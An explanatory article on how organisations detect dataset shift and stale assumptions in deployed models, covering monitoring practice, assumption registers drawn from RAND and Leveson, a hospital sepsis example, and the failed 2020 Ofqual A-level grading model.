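# How organisations notice that a deployed model's world has changed

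## What it means for a deployed model's world to change

A deployed model is a statistical model, a set of programmed rules or an AI model whose outputs affect real decisions or users. Banks use these models to stop card payments that look fraudulent, hospitals use them to warn staff that a patient may be deteriorating, and governments use them to select benefit claims for further review. The organisation that builds a model is its developer, and the one that uses it is its deployer, though often the same organisation does both.

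Every deployed model rests on assumptions, which are the things that must be true of the world for the model to perform as well in use as it did in testing. Suppose a bank tests a fraud model on last year's payments. The result is a good guide to this year only if customers shop roughly as they did, fraudsters use roughly the same tricks, and the payment records still mean the same thing. The bank doesn't control its customers or the fraudsters, and a supplier's software update can change what the records mean overnight.

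Organisations can find out that an assumption no longer holds by writing their assumptions down, testing a model under the conditions it will face, monitoring its inputs and outputs, comparing its predictions with later events, listening to complaints, and repeating the original tests from time to time. They can also give somebody the power to switch the model off. Which of these measures will work depends a good deal on the kind of change.

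### Three ways for the data to shift

Researchers call a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives dataset shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sets out definitions that several later papers start from. Here x stands for the features the model receives about a case, such as a payment's amount, time and place, and y for the outcome it predicts, such as fraud or no fraud. P(x) is the mix of cases, and P(y) is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the link between features and outcome, such as the share of payments with similar features that are fraudulent. Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between development and use. Since P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), the difference must come from the mix of cases,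 the link, or both.

In input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters behave as before. Input shift can still do harm because a model learns the relationship only from the cases in its training data and may predict poorly on others. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups, because no picture in its training set had a face filling the frame.

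The base rate P(y) can also change while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed. Flu causes much the same fever and cough in July as in January, but far fewer patients with those symptoms have flu in July. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(y|x) may then change too. For example, the symptoms might be ten times as common among people with flu as among people without it. If 10% of patients have flu in winter, the odds that a patient with the symptoms has flu are 10 × (10/90), or a probability of about 53%. If 1% have it in summer, the odds are 10 × (1/99), or a probability of about 9%. A model trained on winter patients would still predict 53% in summer, so it would lose its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

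In concept drift, the link between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes. A pair of jeans may count as fashionable one year and not a few years later, so a model that learned fashion from old photographs will misjudge it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest form of shift that researchers had tackled. One difficulty is that the inputs may not change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every animal people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa, while the photographs stay the same. Detecting such a change requires either outcome data, which are records of what happened in the cases the model judged, or a person who already knows that the meaning has changed.

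These kinds of change also call for different remedies. For input shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes retraining on the old cases with more weight on those that resemble the new ones. Each weight is the ratio of how common such a case is now to how common it was in training. This method needs no new outcomes, but it fails for kinds of cases that never occurred in training, because their weight would be infinite. For a changed base rate, a developer can calculate the new rate from the model's known error rates. If a model flags 90% of true cases and 10% of the rest, and this month it flags 26% of all cases, then the base rate p solves 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, which gives 20%. This works only if P(x|y) has stayed fixed. For slow concept drift, the chapter recommends further training on recent data. For drastic drift, it says there is little alternative to collecting new outcomes and training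 again from scratch.

Input shift is also called covariate shift, population drift or data drift, and a base-rate change is also called prior probability shift or label shift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that new terms have kept appearing since 2012. Some usages conflict. For example, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions rather than in actual outcomes.

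Moreno-Torres and colleagues also set aside cases in which the mix of cases and the link between inputs and outcomes change together, partly because they thought these were rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve. It seems doubtful that such changes are rarer during large events. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in April 2020. By then the pandemic had changed both who the patients were and how fever related to bacterial sepsis, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

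### Wrong from the first day, or gone stale

Some deployed models never worked, although talk of a model's world changing suggests that they once did. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift, in which the world changes after the model is developed, from setting drift, in which a deployer uses a model somewhere unlike the place its data came from.

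Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, hormones, diet and drinking habits. Those differences would not distinguish real patients from healthy men of the same age. The usual methods of correction would probably not have helped.

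*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* measures a mismatch of this sort. The system had an F1 score of 0.831 in its training setting and 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) with recall (the share of true cases that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1. In the training data, 48.4% of the X-rays were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital. The training images came from two types of machine, and the hospital's images came from one. Many of the abnormal scans the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

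Part of the fall in F1 comes from abnormal scans being scarcer, which lowers the score even if the system reads each scan as well as before. If precision and recall were equal in development, and the development test had the same proportion of abnormal scans as the training set, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.74, which is roughly half of the fall. The machines, the fractures and the extra clinical information that the hospital's radiologists had would have to account for the rest.

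A model goes stale when the setting it once fitted changes. Finlayson and colleagues group the causes in hospitals under technology, population and setting, and behaviour. For example, a more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means, an urban hospital buys rural practices and acquires their patients, or new payment rules lead doctors to record a diagnosis more often. Using the model can also change its setting. In an invented example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more reliably than applicants in trainers, and starts to lend accordingly. Soon all its applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before.

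Who is to blame for a model's errors depends partly on whether it was wrong from the start or went stale. Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and the formula that set England's A-level grades in 2020 were both wrong from their first use. The people to question in such cases are the developer who chose the data or the rules and the deployer who approved the result. When a model goes stale, the approval may have been sound, and the people to question are those who ran the model afterwards. They need to explain what they were monitoring and how long they took to notice the change.

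The repair also depends on whether the model went stale or never fitted. A deployer with a stale model can look for the date of the change, review the decisions that followed it, and recalibrate the model or retrain it on newer data. If the model never fitted, the deployer has no good earlier version to go back to and has to review every decision since launch.

When somebody first suspects a problem, though, nobody knows whether the model was always wrong or has gone stale. A nurse who finds the alerts senseless cannot tell whether they ever made sense. An organisation therefore cannot reserve testing for models that were always wrong and monitoring for models that went stale. Monitoring also needs a baseline from development. If staff at Phu Tho had used the hospital's own first months as the baseline, a steady 27.9% of abnormal scans would have given them no cause for alarm.

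### Failure without a software error

Engineers watch ordinary software for outages, slow responses and error messages. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine-learning system can pass all of these checks while its predictions get worse, which they describe as silent failure. The program receives a well-formed record, performs the specified calculation and returns a valid number. A risk score of 80% is a valid output whether the true risk is 80% or 8%, and the program has no record of the true risk to compare it with. Finlayson and colleagues describe a routine update to a hospital's electronic records that changes the definition of a variable, so that the field still holds a value but the prediction is wrong.

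People therefore have to notice the change themselves or set up a way to detect it. Naveed and colleagues find that detection and alerting are now largely automatic, but people still choose what to measure and investigate what an alert means, and a drift alert does not establish the drift's cause or consequences. In hospitals, Finlayson and colleagues look first to clinicians, who can compare a model's output with their own judgement. They want the committee in charge of AI to make reporting easy and to tell the person who reported a concern what became of it.

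### From a signal to an action

For a change in the world to change how an organisation uses its model, there must be a signal, someone must see it, someone must understand it, and someone with the authority to respond must act. If any of these is missing, the model keeps running as before.

Practitioners report problems all along this chain. Naveed and colleagues counted the difficulties described in 94 sources. The most common, in 31 sources, is working out where in a system a fault began. Thirty sources describe unclear responsibilities, divided ownership and missing skills, but only ten sources offer anything to address them. Fifteen describe outcomes that arrive late or never, which leaves no direct signal of performance, and fifteen describe badly set alerts, which staff learn to ignore. By contrast, only nine sources report difficulty measuring drift and 18 address it, so tool builders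 seem to have worked hardest on the part of the problem that suits software.

The same review divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. No stage covers getting permission to respond. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" It also records a complaint that organisations often have no clear plan for handling an anomaly after detecting it.

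### How little is known about what works

The NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and dated March 2026, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people
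- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring catches a failure. It concentrates on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), so some of its findings will apply better than others to a hospital risk score.

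Naveed and colleagues asked more directly whether anyone had shown that the tools work. Of their 94 sources, 37 were academic and 57 were grey literature such as preprints, company websites and tool documentation. Of the 78 sources that described an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine reported one in live production. The review excluded approaches that had no link to practitioners or to real deployment, so these were not purely laboratory ideas.

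Of the 45 unevaluated cases, 42 come from the grey literature, mostly from vendors' websites, where few people would expect a controlled study. The tools may work well, but deployers have little evidence for choosing between them, especially for concept drift, which is monitored in only two of the 94 sources. The existing evaluations mostly measure how accurately and quickly a monitor detects a fault. Far fewer measure whether staff could use the result, or whether anything improved once they had it.

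## Writing down what a model takes for granted

An organisation can check an assumption only after somebody has identified it, and much of the knowledge about what a model assumes stays with individual engineers. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers typically use their own judgement to choose a new model's alert rules, such as a rule that raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. They often record these rules only in Slack conversations or personal notes, where other teams can't find them.

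One example is a model that predicts which customers a website is about to lose. A sudden drop in visits from younger users triggers an alert. If a marketing campaign has brought in older shoppers for a few weeks, the engineer can ignore the alert. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining, and if somebody has changed the format of the logs, the data need repair. The alert looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineer has to know what the visit figure depends on and whom to ask.

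An assumption register is a maintained list of a model's assumptions, each with an owner, a signal to watch and an agreed response. British government analysts keep a similar document called an assumptions log. *Definitions and concepts*, a draft chapter of the UK government's *The AQuA Book* (2025), describes this log as a register. The accompanying *Assumptions and decision log guide* warns that assumptions can become obsolete. One template, the *assumptions and issues log*, has fields for an outside expert's review, the next review date and a risk score.

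### Finding the assumptions

The method comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a technique that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been projecting trends into a likely future and planning for that. RAND's researchers instead started from an existing plan and asked what it took for granted. They looked for statements that reflected a choice. For example, an army that stresses offensive operations must believe something about its future wars that makes attack the better option. A promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals much less, because any army would want them.

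Somebody building a register can put the same question to the choices behind a model:

- **Training data:** which years, places, machines and coding systems the records came from, and who entered them
- **Validation design:** whom the test left out, and what counted as a correct answer
- **Intended use:** which decision the output informs, and about whom
- **Surrounding workflow:** when staff enter the data, and what they do with the result

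A bank that tests a fraud model against cases its investigators have confirmed is assuming that the investigators find most kinds of fraud.

The workflow is easy to neglect because it lies outside the model. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts RAND's method to accident prevention and extends it to managers, training and staffing. Its "leading indicators" are warning signs that a safety assumption is weakening, has failed or was wrong from the start. The paper describes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Both the aircraft's collision-avoidance system and air traffic control could tell pilots to climb or descend. The designers assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey the onboard system if the instructions conflicted, and that airlines would train them to do so. The control centre had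 been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and the airline had long failed to give that training, but apparently nobody was checking whether the assumptions held.

### Deciding which ones to watch

A large plan can rest on hundreds of assumptions. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar concentrates on those that are both load-bearing (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (future events could plausibly overturn them). For a deployed model, an assumption is more load-bearing if more decisions would go wrong, or the consequences would be worse, should it prove false. Its vulnerability depends on the period considered, which could be the time until the next full revalidation.

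If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues at RAND suggest ranking the assumptions by importance multiplied by the probability of failure, and dropping the lowest. Leveson distrusts such probabilities. A battery problem on Boeing's 787 was assumed to occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times as often. She would keep every assumption that could fail and rank them by how bad the result would be. Dewar and colleagues partly concede the point, since a planner might have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely.

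Keeping every assumption in the register also has drawbacks. Leveson reports that before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, it was collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict the loss. A sensible compromise is to choose which assumptions to register by how severe the consequences would be if they proved false, and to use the likelihood of that only to decide how often somebody checks them.

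### Signals, thresholds and owners

RAND's planners use the term "signpost" for an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. A signpost doesn't have to be a statistic. In the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering an expensive North Sea gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices held up. Prices depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet oil and gas, so Shell's planners listed the people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. Similarly, a hospital can learn from a signed merger agreement that new patients are coming, months before any of them appear in its data.

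When the signal is a number, somebody has to decide which values matter. The UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles handles this with safety performance indicators. It has developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. (Researchers have since proposed safety cases for frontier models.) *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer must revise the argument. A camera's 1% rate of missed detections is not an indicator by itself, because it leaves open how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Requiring every indicator to test a claim also discourages collections like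 NASA's 600.

Some thresholds make sense only across many vehicles or many decisions. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. Suppose a fleet drives that far each month and averages exactly one such incident a month, with incidents independent of one another. It will still have two or more in about 26% of months, and four or more in about 2%. A monthly threshold of two would therefore give a false alarm roughly every four months. Raising it to four would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, but it would then take seven months on average to detect a doubling of the true rate.

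The register should also record what the organisation will do about each assumption. RAND's planners distinguish shaping actions, which help an assumption to stay true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. As a shaping action, a deployer might require a data supplier to give notice before changing a field. As a hedging action, it might keep staff practised in working without the model. Leveson wants people to agree on responses in advance, because they tend to explain away bad news when it conflicts with their other goals. For the same reason, she suggests that the owner may need to be someone outside the project. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before the gas leak of 1984, the company switched off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. To prevent a similar change, the manager whose model is triggering alerts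 should not be able to change the alert threshold alone.

### Three entries for a hospital model

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that reported the shutdown of Michigan's sepsis alert, contains a checklist that a hospital can use for its first entries. The checklist has 14 questions: three about technology, six about population and setting, and five about behaviour. Each comes with an example, ways to recognise the change and possible remedies. The job of recognising changes is split between a governance committee, which can see planned changes and hospital-wide statistics, and frontline clinicians, who may be the first to notice a new form or an unusual group of patients. The checklist does not set thresholds or review dates, and it leaves each hospital to name the people responsible.

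Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis. The model's inputs include diagnoses from earlier visits, and its developer trained it to predict which patients doctors would record as having sepsis. Three of the checklist's questions could become the following entries. The thresholds and dates are illustrative.

| | New diagnostic codes | Merger with rural practices | New payment for sepsis |
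|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Each code covers the same patients as in the training data | The model works as well for current patients as for those in the hospital's test | Doctors record sepsis in the same kinds of patient as during training |
| **Origin** | Training data | Validation design | Surrounding workflow |
| **What depends on it** | Every input that uses past diagnoses | Alerts for all the new patients | Every accuracy check and retraining that uses recorded diagnoses |
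| **Chance of failure** | Near certain at a switch | High if the new patients are older or sicker | High if sepsis pays better than other diagnoses |
| **Owner** | Head of medical records | Committee's statistician | Lead physician for sepsis |
| **Signal** | Notice of a switch; weekly share of patients in each diagnostic category | Merger agreement; monthly share of admissions from the new practices | Notice of new rules; monthly recorded cases, beside a count from test results and treatment |
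| **Threshold** | Any switch, or a 20% change in a category | Any merger, or 5% of admissions from a group absent from the test | Any new rule, or a 20% gap between the growth of the two counts |
| **Clinicians report** | New forms or templates that IT staff missed | Patients unlike those the ward usually sees | Changes in how colleagues choose codes |
| **Review date** | Three months before a switch, then weekly for two months | Day of the merger, then quarterly | One month before new rules take effect, then monthly |
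| **Response** | Translate the codes and compare scores on the same records; retrain if some codes have no equivalent | Run the model on new patients with scores hidden from staff; compare with outcomes; recalibrate or retrain | Relabel a sample of cases from patients' charts; retest and, if necessary, retrain on those labels |

Such changes can be large. The checklist's appendix, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cites a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the American switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became over 20% more or less common. At that rate, about ten of the categories in a model that used 60 would cross the threshold at once, so the owner should have the translation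 ready before the switch.

The closest evidence for the merger comes from a model that predicts rheumatoid arthritis outcomes. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 on data from a university hospital to 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Nobody could have predicted the size of this drop from the new patients' ages and illnesses, so the response includes a trial with hidden scores.

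Retraining could be the wrong response to the change described in the payment entry. After American authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled almost immediately and severe cases rose 2.8-fold, while the recorded death rate fell. Doctors were probably giving the label to milder cases, so an unchanged model would appear to miss many patients. The checklist recommends retraining or tuning the model as needed, but if the new labels came from billing records, retraining would fit the model to the payment rules. The supplement suggests using clinical definitions of sepsis that don't depend on billing, and the entry's response follows that advice.

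### Assumptions nobody thought to state

The most serious objection to registers is that people write down what they already have in mind. RAND's own work for the Army supports this objection. Dewar and colleagues found 15 explicit and eight implicit assumptions behind a plan for future warfare. They printed nine as examples and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones were arguably important.

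Models trained on data make the problem worse, because they can depend on patterns that nobody chose. The supplement describes a study of hospital records in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. Such a model would depend on doctors continuing to order tests at the same times. Another model, built to find hip fractures in X-rays, had learned to rely on the type of scanner. Interviewing the developers would not have revealed these assumptions, because the developers had never made them. Finding such dependencies requires experiments on the model.

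Outsiders can help find assumptions that people hold without noticing. Dewar recommends showing them the list with a note that these are all the assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add an obvious one that is missing. The RAND team also asked colleagues to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should be doing. A deployer could ask a nurse or a fraud investigator to imagine returning after two years away and to list the ten questions they would want answered before trusting the model again.

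The register can also include a few entries about overall results, such as the share of alerts that prove correct. These can reveal a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, though usually later than a specific signal would. When something goes wrong without warning, Leveson would have the organisation add the missing assumption and find out why the original search missed it.

### Registers that become paperwork

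A register can also be complete when written and useless a few years later. The space shuttle Challenger relied on pairs of rubber seals, assuming that one would hold if the other failed. According to Leveson, tests disproved this many years before the fatal launch in 1986, but nobody updated the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the leak listed most of the practices that led to it, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them.

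Official guidance does not seem enough to prevent this. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on British departments' lists, nine years after the Treasury reviewed how government checks its models. Public Finance's *NAO* (2022) reports that the auditors still found weaknesses that put value for money at risk. This is only indirect evidence about registers of assumptions, since the departments' lists are of models.

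The best remedy is probably to attach the register to work people already have to do. If the IT department cannot close a change request until the owners of the affected entries have responded, people will pay attention to the register when it matters. Leveson also advises removing checks that don't help prevent accidents, and revisiting the whole list periodically. An organisation can measure the register's decay quite easily by counting the entries whose review date has passed.

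### Whether registers catch anything

The most concrete trial took place at a drinking-water treatment plant. Leveson reports that researchers looked for warning signs there using a structured method based on her own. They found 43, six of which the operators were already using. Managers and staff thought 14 of the signs were important enough to add to the plant's safety system. A systematic search can evidently find signs that experienced operators don't yet use but would want. The trial did not establish whether any of the 14 later warned of a real problem.

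Dewar recounts that in late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, which meant the team had identified the assumption that mattered too late to make much difference.

Dewar admits it is hard to count surprises that never happened. The 1993 report judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and noted that a real test would need a competing plan to run alongside. For deployed models, that would mean comparing similar organisations with and without registers, and measuring how long each took to notice a change. None of these studies made that comparison. The argument for keeping a register therefore rests mostly on accidents in which someone could have checked a failed assumption, and on the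 modest effort of writing assumptions down. Leveson documented the assumptions behind the collision-avoidance system while taking part in its certification, and found the effort reasonable, though she calls this anecdotal.

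## Testing a model for the conditions it will meet

A false assumption does the least harm if developers find it before launch. They usually look for one by testing the model on past cases whose outcomes they know. In August 2020, exam boards in England graded about 275,000 A-level students with the help of a statistical model that had done well in such a test, but the exams regulator abandoned the results within a week.

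### Grades without exams

Students in England usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary announced that schools would close because of the coronavirus and that the summer's exams would not take place. Ministers still wanted students to receive grades, and on 31 March they directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to standardise grades across schools and keep the national distribution similar to that of earlier years.

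Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject if teaching and exams had gone ahead, and for the student's rank among everyone the school had entered for that subject. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains why it wanted both. In earlier research, about a third of teachers' forecasts had been too high, half right and a sixth too low. Teachers were better at ranking students, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. The ranking also let Ofqual lower the weakest of a school's predicted Bs without lowering them all.

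The forecasts did turn out high. Teachers predicted an A* for 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% of results in 2019, and an A or better for 37.7%, compared with 25.2%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their students would do on a good day.

### How the model set grades

Ofqual compared 11 methods and chose one it called Direct Centre-level Performance, a "centre" being a school or college. The model assumes that a school will do as well in a subject as it did over the previous three years, unless this year's students had better or worse results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. For each school, subject and grade, the calculation goes as follows:

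1. Find C, the share of the school's students in 2017–2019 who got that grade or better.
2. Divide A-level students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score, and find how often each band got that grade or better in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, and 12.3% of the fourth band.
3. Apply those national rates to the school's past students. The result, p, is the share who would have got the grade or better if they had done as well as similar students elsewhere.
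4. Do the same for this year's students to get q.
5. Find r, the share of students with usable GCSE records. If the share differs between past and present students, take the lower figure.
6. Calculate P, the predicted share of this year's students who get the grade or better: P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p).
7. Hand out the grades down the school's rank order, matching the predicted shares as closely as possible.
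8. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally so that overall results fit a national prediction.

The formula simplifies to C + r(q − p). It starts from the school's record and adds the improvement predicted from the new students' GCSEs, scaled down if many GCSE records are missing.

Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A*. Based on GCSE results, the expected share was 9% for those students and is 12% for this year's class. Usable records exist for 80% of students. Then P = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × (10% + 12% − 9%) = 2% + 10.4% = 12.4%.

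In a class of 15, 12.4% is 1.86 students, which rounds to two, so the top two in the rank order get an A*. Rounding can also take a grade away. A class of 15 needs a prediction of at least 3.3%, or half a student, to get its first A*. Suppose a school has had no A* in three years and has a slightly stronger class this year, with q = 4%, p = 2% and r = 1. The prediction is 2%, or 0.3 of a student, so nobody gets an A* at this stage. The best student may have had outstanding GCSEs, but they are only a small part of the class's q, and the calculation does not use her teachers' prediction of an A*.

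The national adjustment could still move students near a boundary. To decide who should move first, the model gave every student an imaginary mark on a scale with 100 marks per grade. In the class with two A* students, the first would be 73 marks above the boundary and the second 19. If the country had too many A* grades, the second student would be much more likely to drop to an A.

Small classes needed different treatment, since the grades of three or four past students are a poor guide to the next student's. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year, n, and the total over the three earlier years, m, which is 2/(1/n + 1/m). Above 15, the model alone set the school's distribution of grades. Below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. In between, it blended the two. A school that enters 15 students every year scores 22.5, so it gets the model's distribution.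 One that enters eight scores 12, which gives the teachers' distribution a weight of 30%, and one that enters three scores 4.5 and keeps its teachers' grades.

Because teachers' grades were generally higher, this rule favoured subjects with small classes. About 72% of the schools entering students for Latin kept their teachers' grades, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools kept them, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction. Ofqual had expected something like this but decided not to mark down larger classes to compensate. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably explains part of that difference.

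### What the accuracy test measured

To test the model, Ofqual used it to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' results, then compared the predictions with the grades students had received. Its main measure was the rate of exact matches, which it judged broadly similar to how often ordinary examiners' marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. Ofqual also counted predictions that were within one grade. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were that close in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The share was lower for GCSEs, at 12 of 22 subjects, partly because GCSEs have more grades and partly because Ofqual had fewer years of comparable data.

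However, the model needs a rank order, and schools had not submitted one in 2019. Ofqual instead ranked students by their marks in the 2019 exams, the same exams whose grades the model was meant to predict. If four students at a school got an A or better and the model predicted four, the test would always pick the right four. In 2020, teachers had to rank students without any exam marks. Ofqual wrote in its interim report that the only limitation of this substitution was that some students had tied marks, but acknowledged elsewhere in the report that its accuracy figures assume the schools' rank orders are correct.

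A test that ranks students by their exam marks can miss errors that occur when teachers rank them. Suppose half of a large group of students will get a B or better, which is close to the national figure, and the model predicts that share exactly. Suppose also that teachers' rankings have a correlation of 0.8 with exam performance, and that both follow a bell curve. The teachers' rankings would then put 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80%, of students on the correct side of the B boundary. About one student in five would be on the wrong side, but the test would find no errors. Within a single class the correlation is probably lower than 0.8, because classmates tend to be more alike than students in general.

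The rank order was the most important difference between the test and the real use, but there were others.

| | Test on 2019 | Use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank order** | Marks from the exams being predicted | Teachers' judgement |
| **Students' preparation** | A normal school year | Schools closed from March |
| **Small classes** | Model's grades | Teachers' grades, wholly or in part |
| **Correct grade** | Known | Unknown, since nobody sat the exam |
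| **Effect of an error** | A slightly lower average | A student may lose a university place |

As Ofqual points out, the test was probably too pessimistic because of how it treated small classes, where the model is least accurate. Accuracy within one grade is too generous a measure, given how students use their results. If a university has asked for an A and the model gives a B, the result counts as a success in the test, but the student may lose the place.

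Ofqual could have run a harder test without collecting new data. It could have shuffled the 2019 rank orders at random until their correlation with the exam marks fell to the 0.76–0.85 found in earlier research, and then measured accuracy again. It could also have ranked the 2019 students by the grades their teachers had predicted for university applications. Those predictions contain many ties and served a different purpose, and Ofqual might not have been able to match them to students in time, but they were real forecasts made before the exams.

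### The students who did not fit

Before results day, Ofqual looked for students whom the model might have graded unfairly, mainly very able ones at schools with more ordinary results. It published the analysis that December in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. One filter picked out students whose GCSE results were more than two standard deviations above their class average, and a second did the same with teachers' predicted grades. Under both filters, students also had to be in the top two of the rank order and have a model grade that differed from their teachers' grade.

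The GCSE filter flagged 2,485 A-level entries and the teachers' grade filter flagged 2,272, each between 0.3% and 0.4% of the total. Only 701 entries were on both lists, so the filters mostly flagged different students as unusual.

Ofqual's staff then examined individual cases. One student was top of a class of 20, with GCSE results 3.27 standard deviations above the class average. The teachers had predicted an A* and the model gave an A. The teachers' grades for the class averaged only 0.05 of a grade above the model's, so there was little sign that the teachers were generally optimistic, and Ofqual thought the student had potentially lost out. Another student, top of a class of 37, fell from a predicted A* to a C. The teachers' grades for that class averaged 1.19 grades above the model's, so some reduction seemed right, but nobody could establish how large it should have been.

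Ofqual concluded that the filters were too unreliable to build into the model. Two students could have identical records and predictions, yet only one would have got the A*. An automatic correction would have raised some grades wrongly and missed other students who deserved a higher grade. Ofqual therefore left these cases to an appeals process after results day, when schools could supply more evidence.

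That is a good reason not to change grades automatically, but a weaker reason not to ask schools about them. Ofqual itself noted that a key piece of missing information was whether the school considered the student unusual. Exam boards could have asked the schools this about the 4,056 distinct entries on the two lists, though perhaps not in the time left before results day.

### Results day and the withdrawal

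Students received their grades on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or roughly 281,000, and raised about 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. The 4,056 entries that Ofqual's filters had flagged were equal in number to 1.4% of the lowered grades, so even correcting the grade of every unusual student they flagged would have left nearly all the reductions in place.

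Ofqual's interim report, published the same day, presented the figures more favourably, stating that 96.4% of final grades were no more than one grade away from the teachers' grade. National results had also stayed fairly close to those of earlier years, as ministers had asked, with 27.6% of grades at A or better, up 2.4 points on 2019.

The public reacted so badly that Ofqual dropped the model before GCSE results came out on 20 August. Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade. In its later report on outliers, Ofqual apologised for the distress and wrote that the original grades had failed to command public confidence. The appeals process for unusual students was never used.

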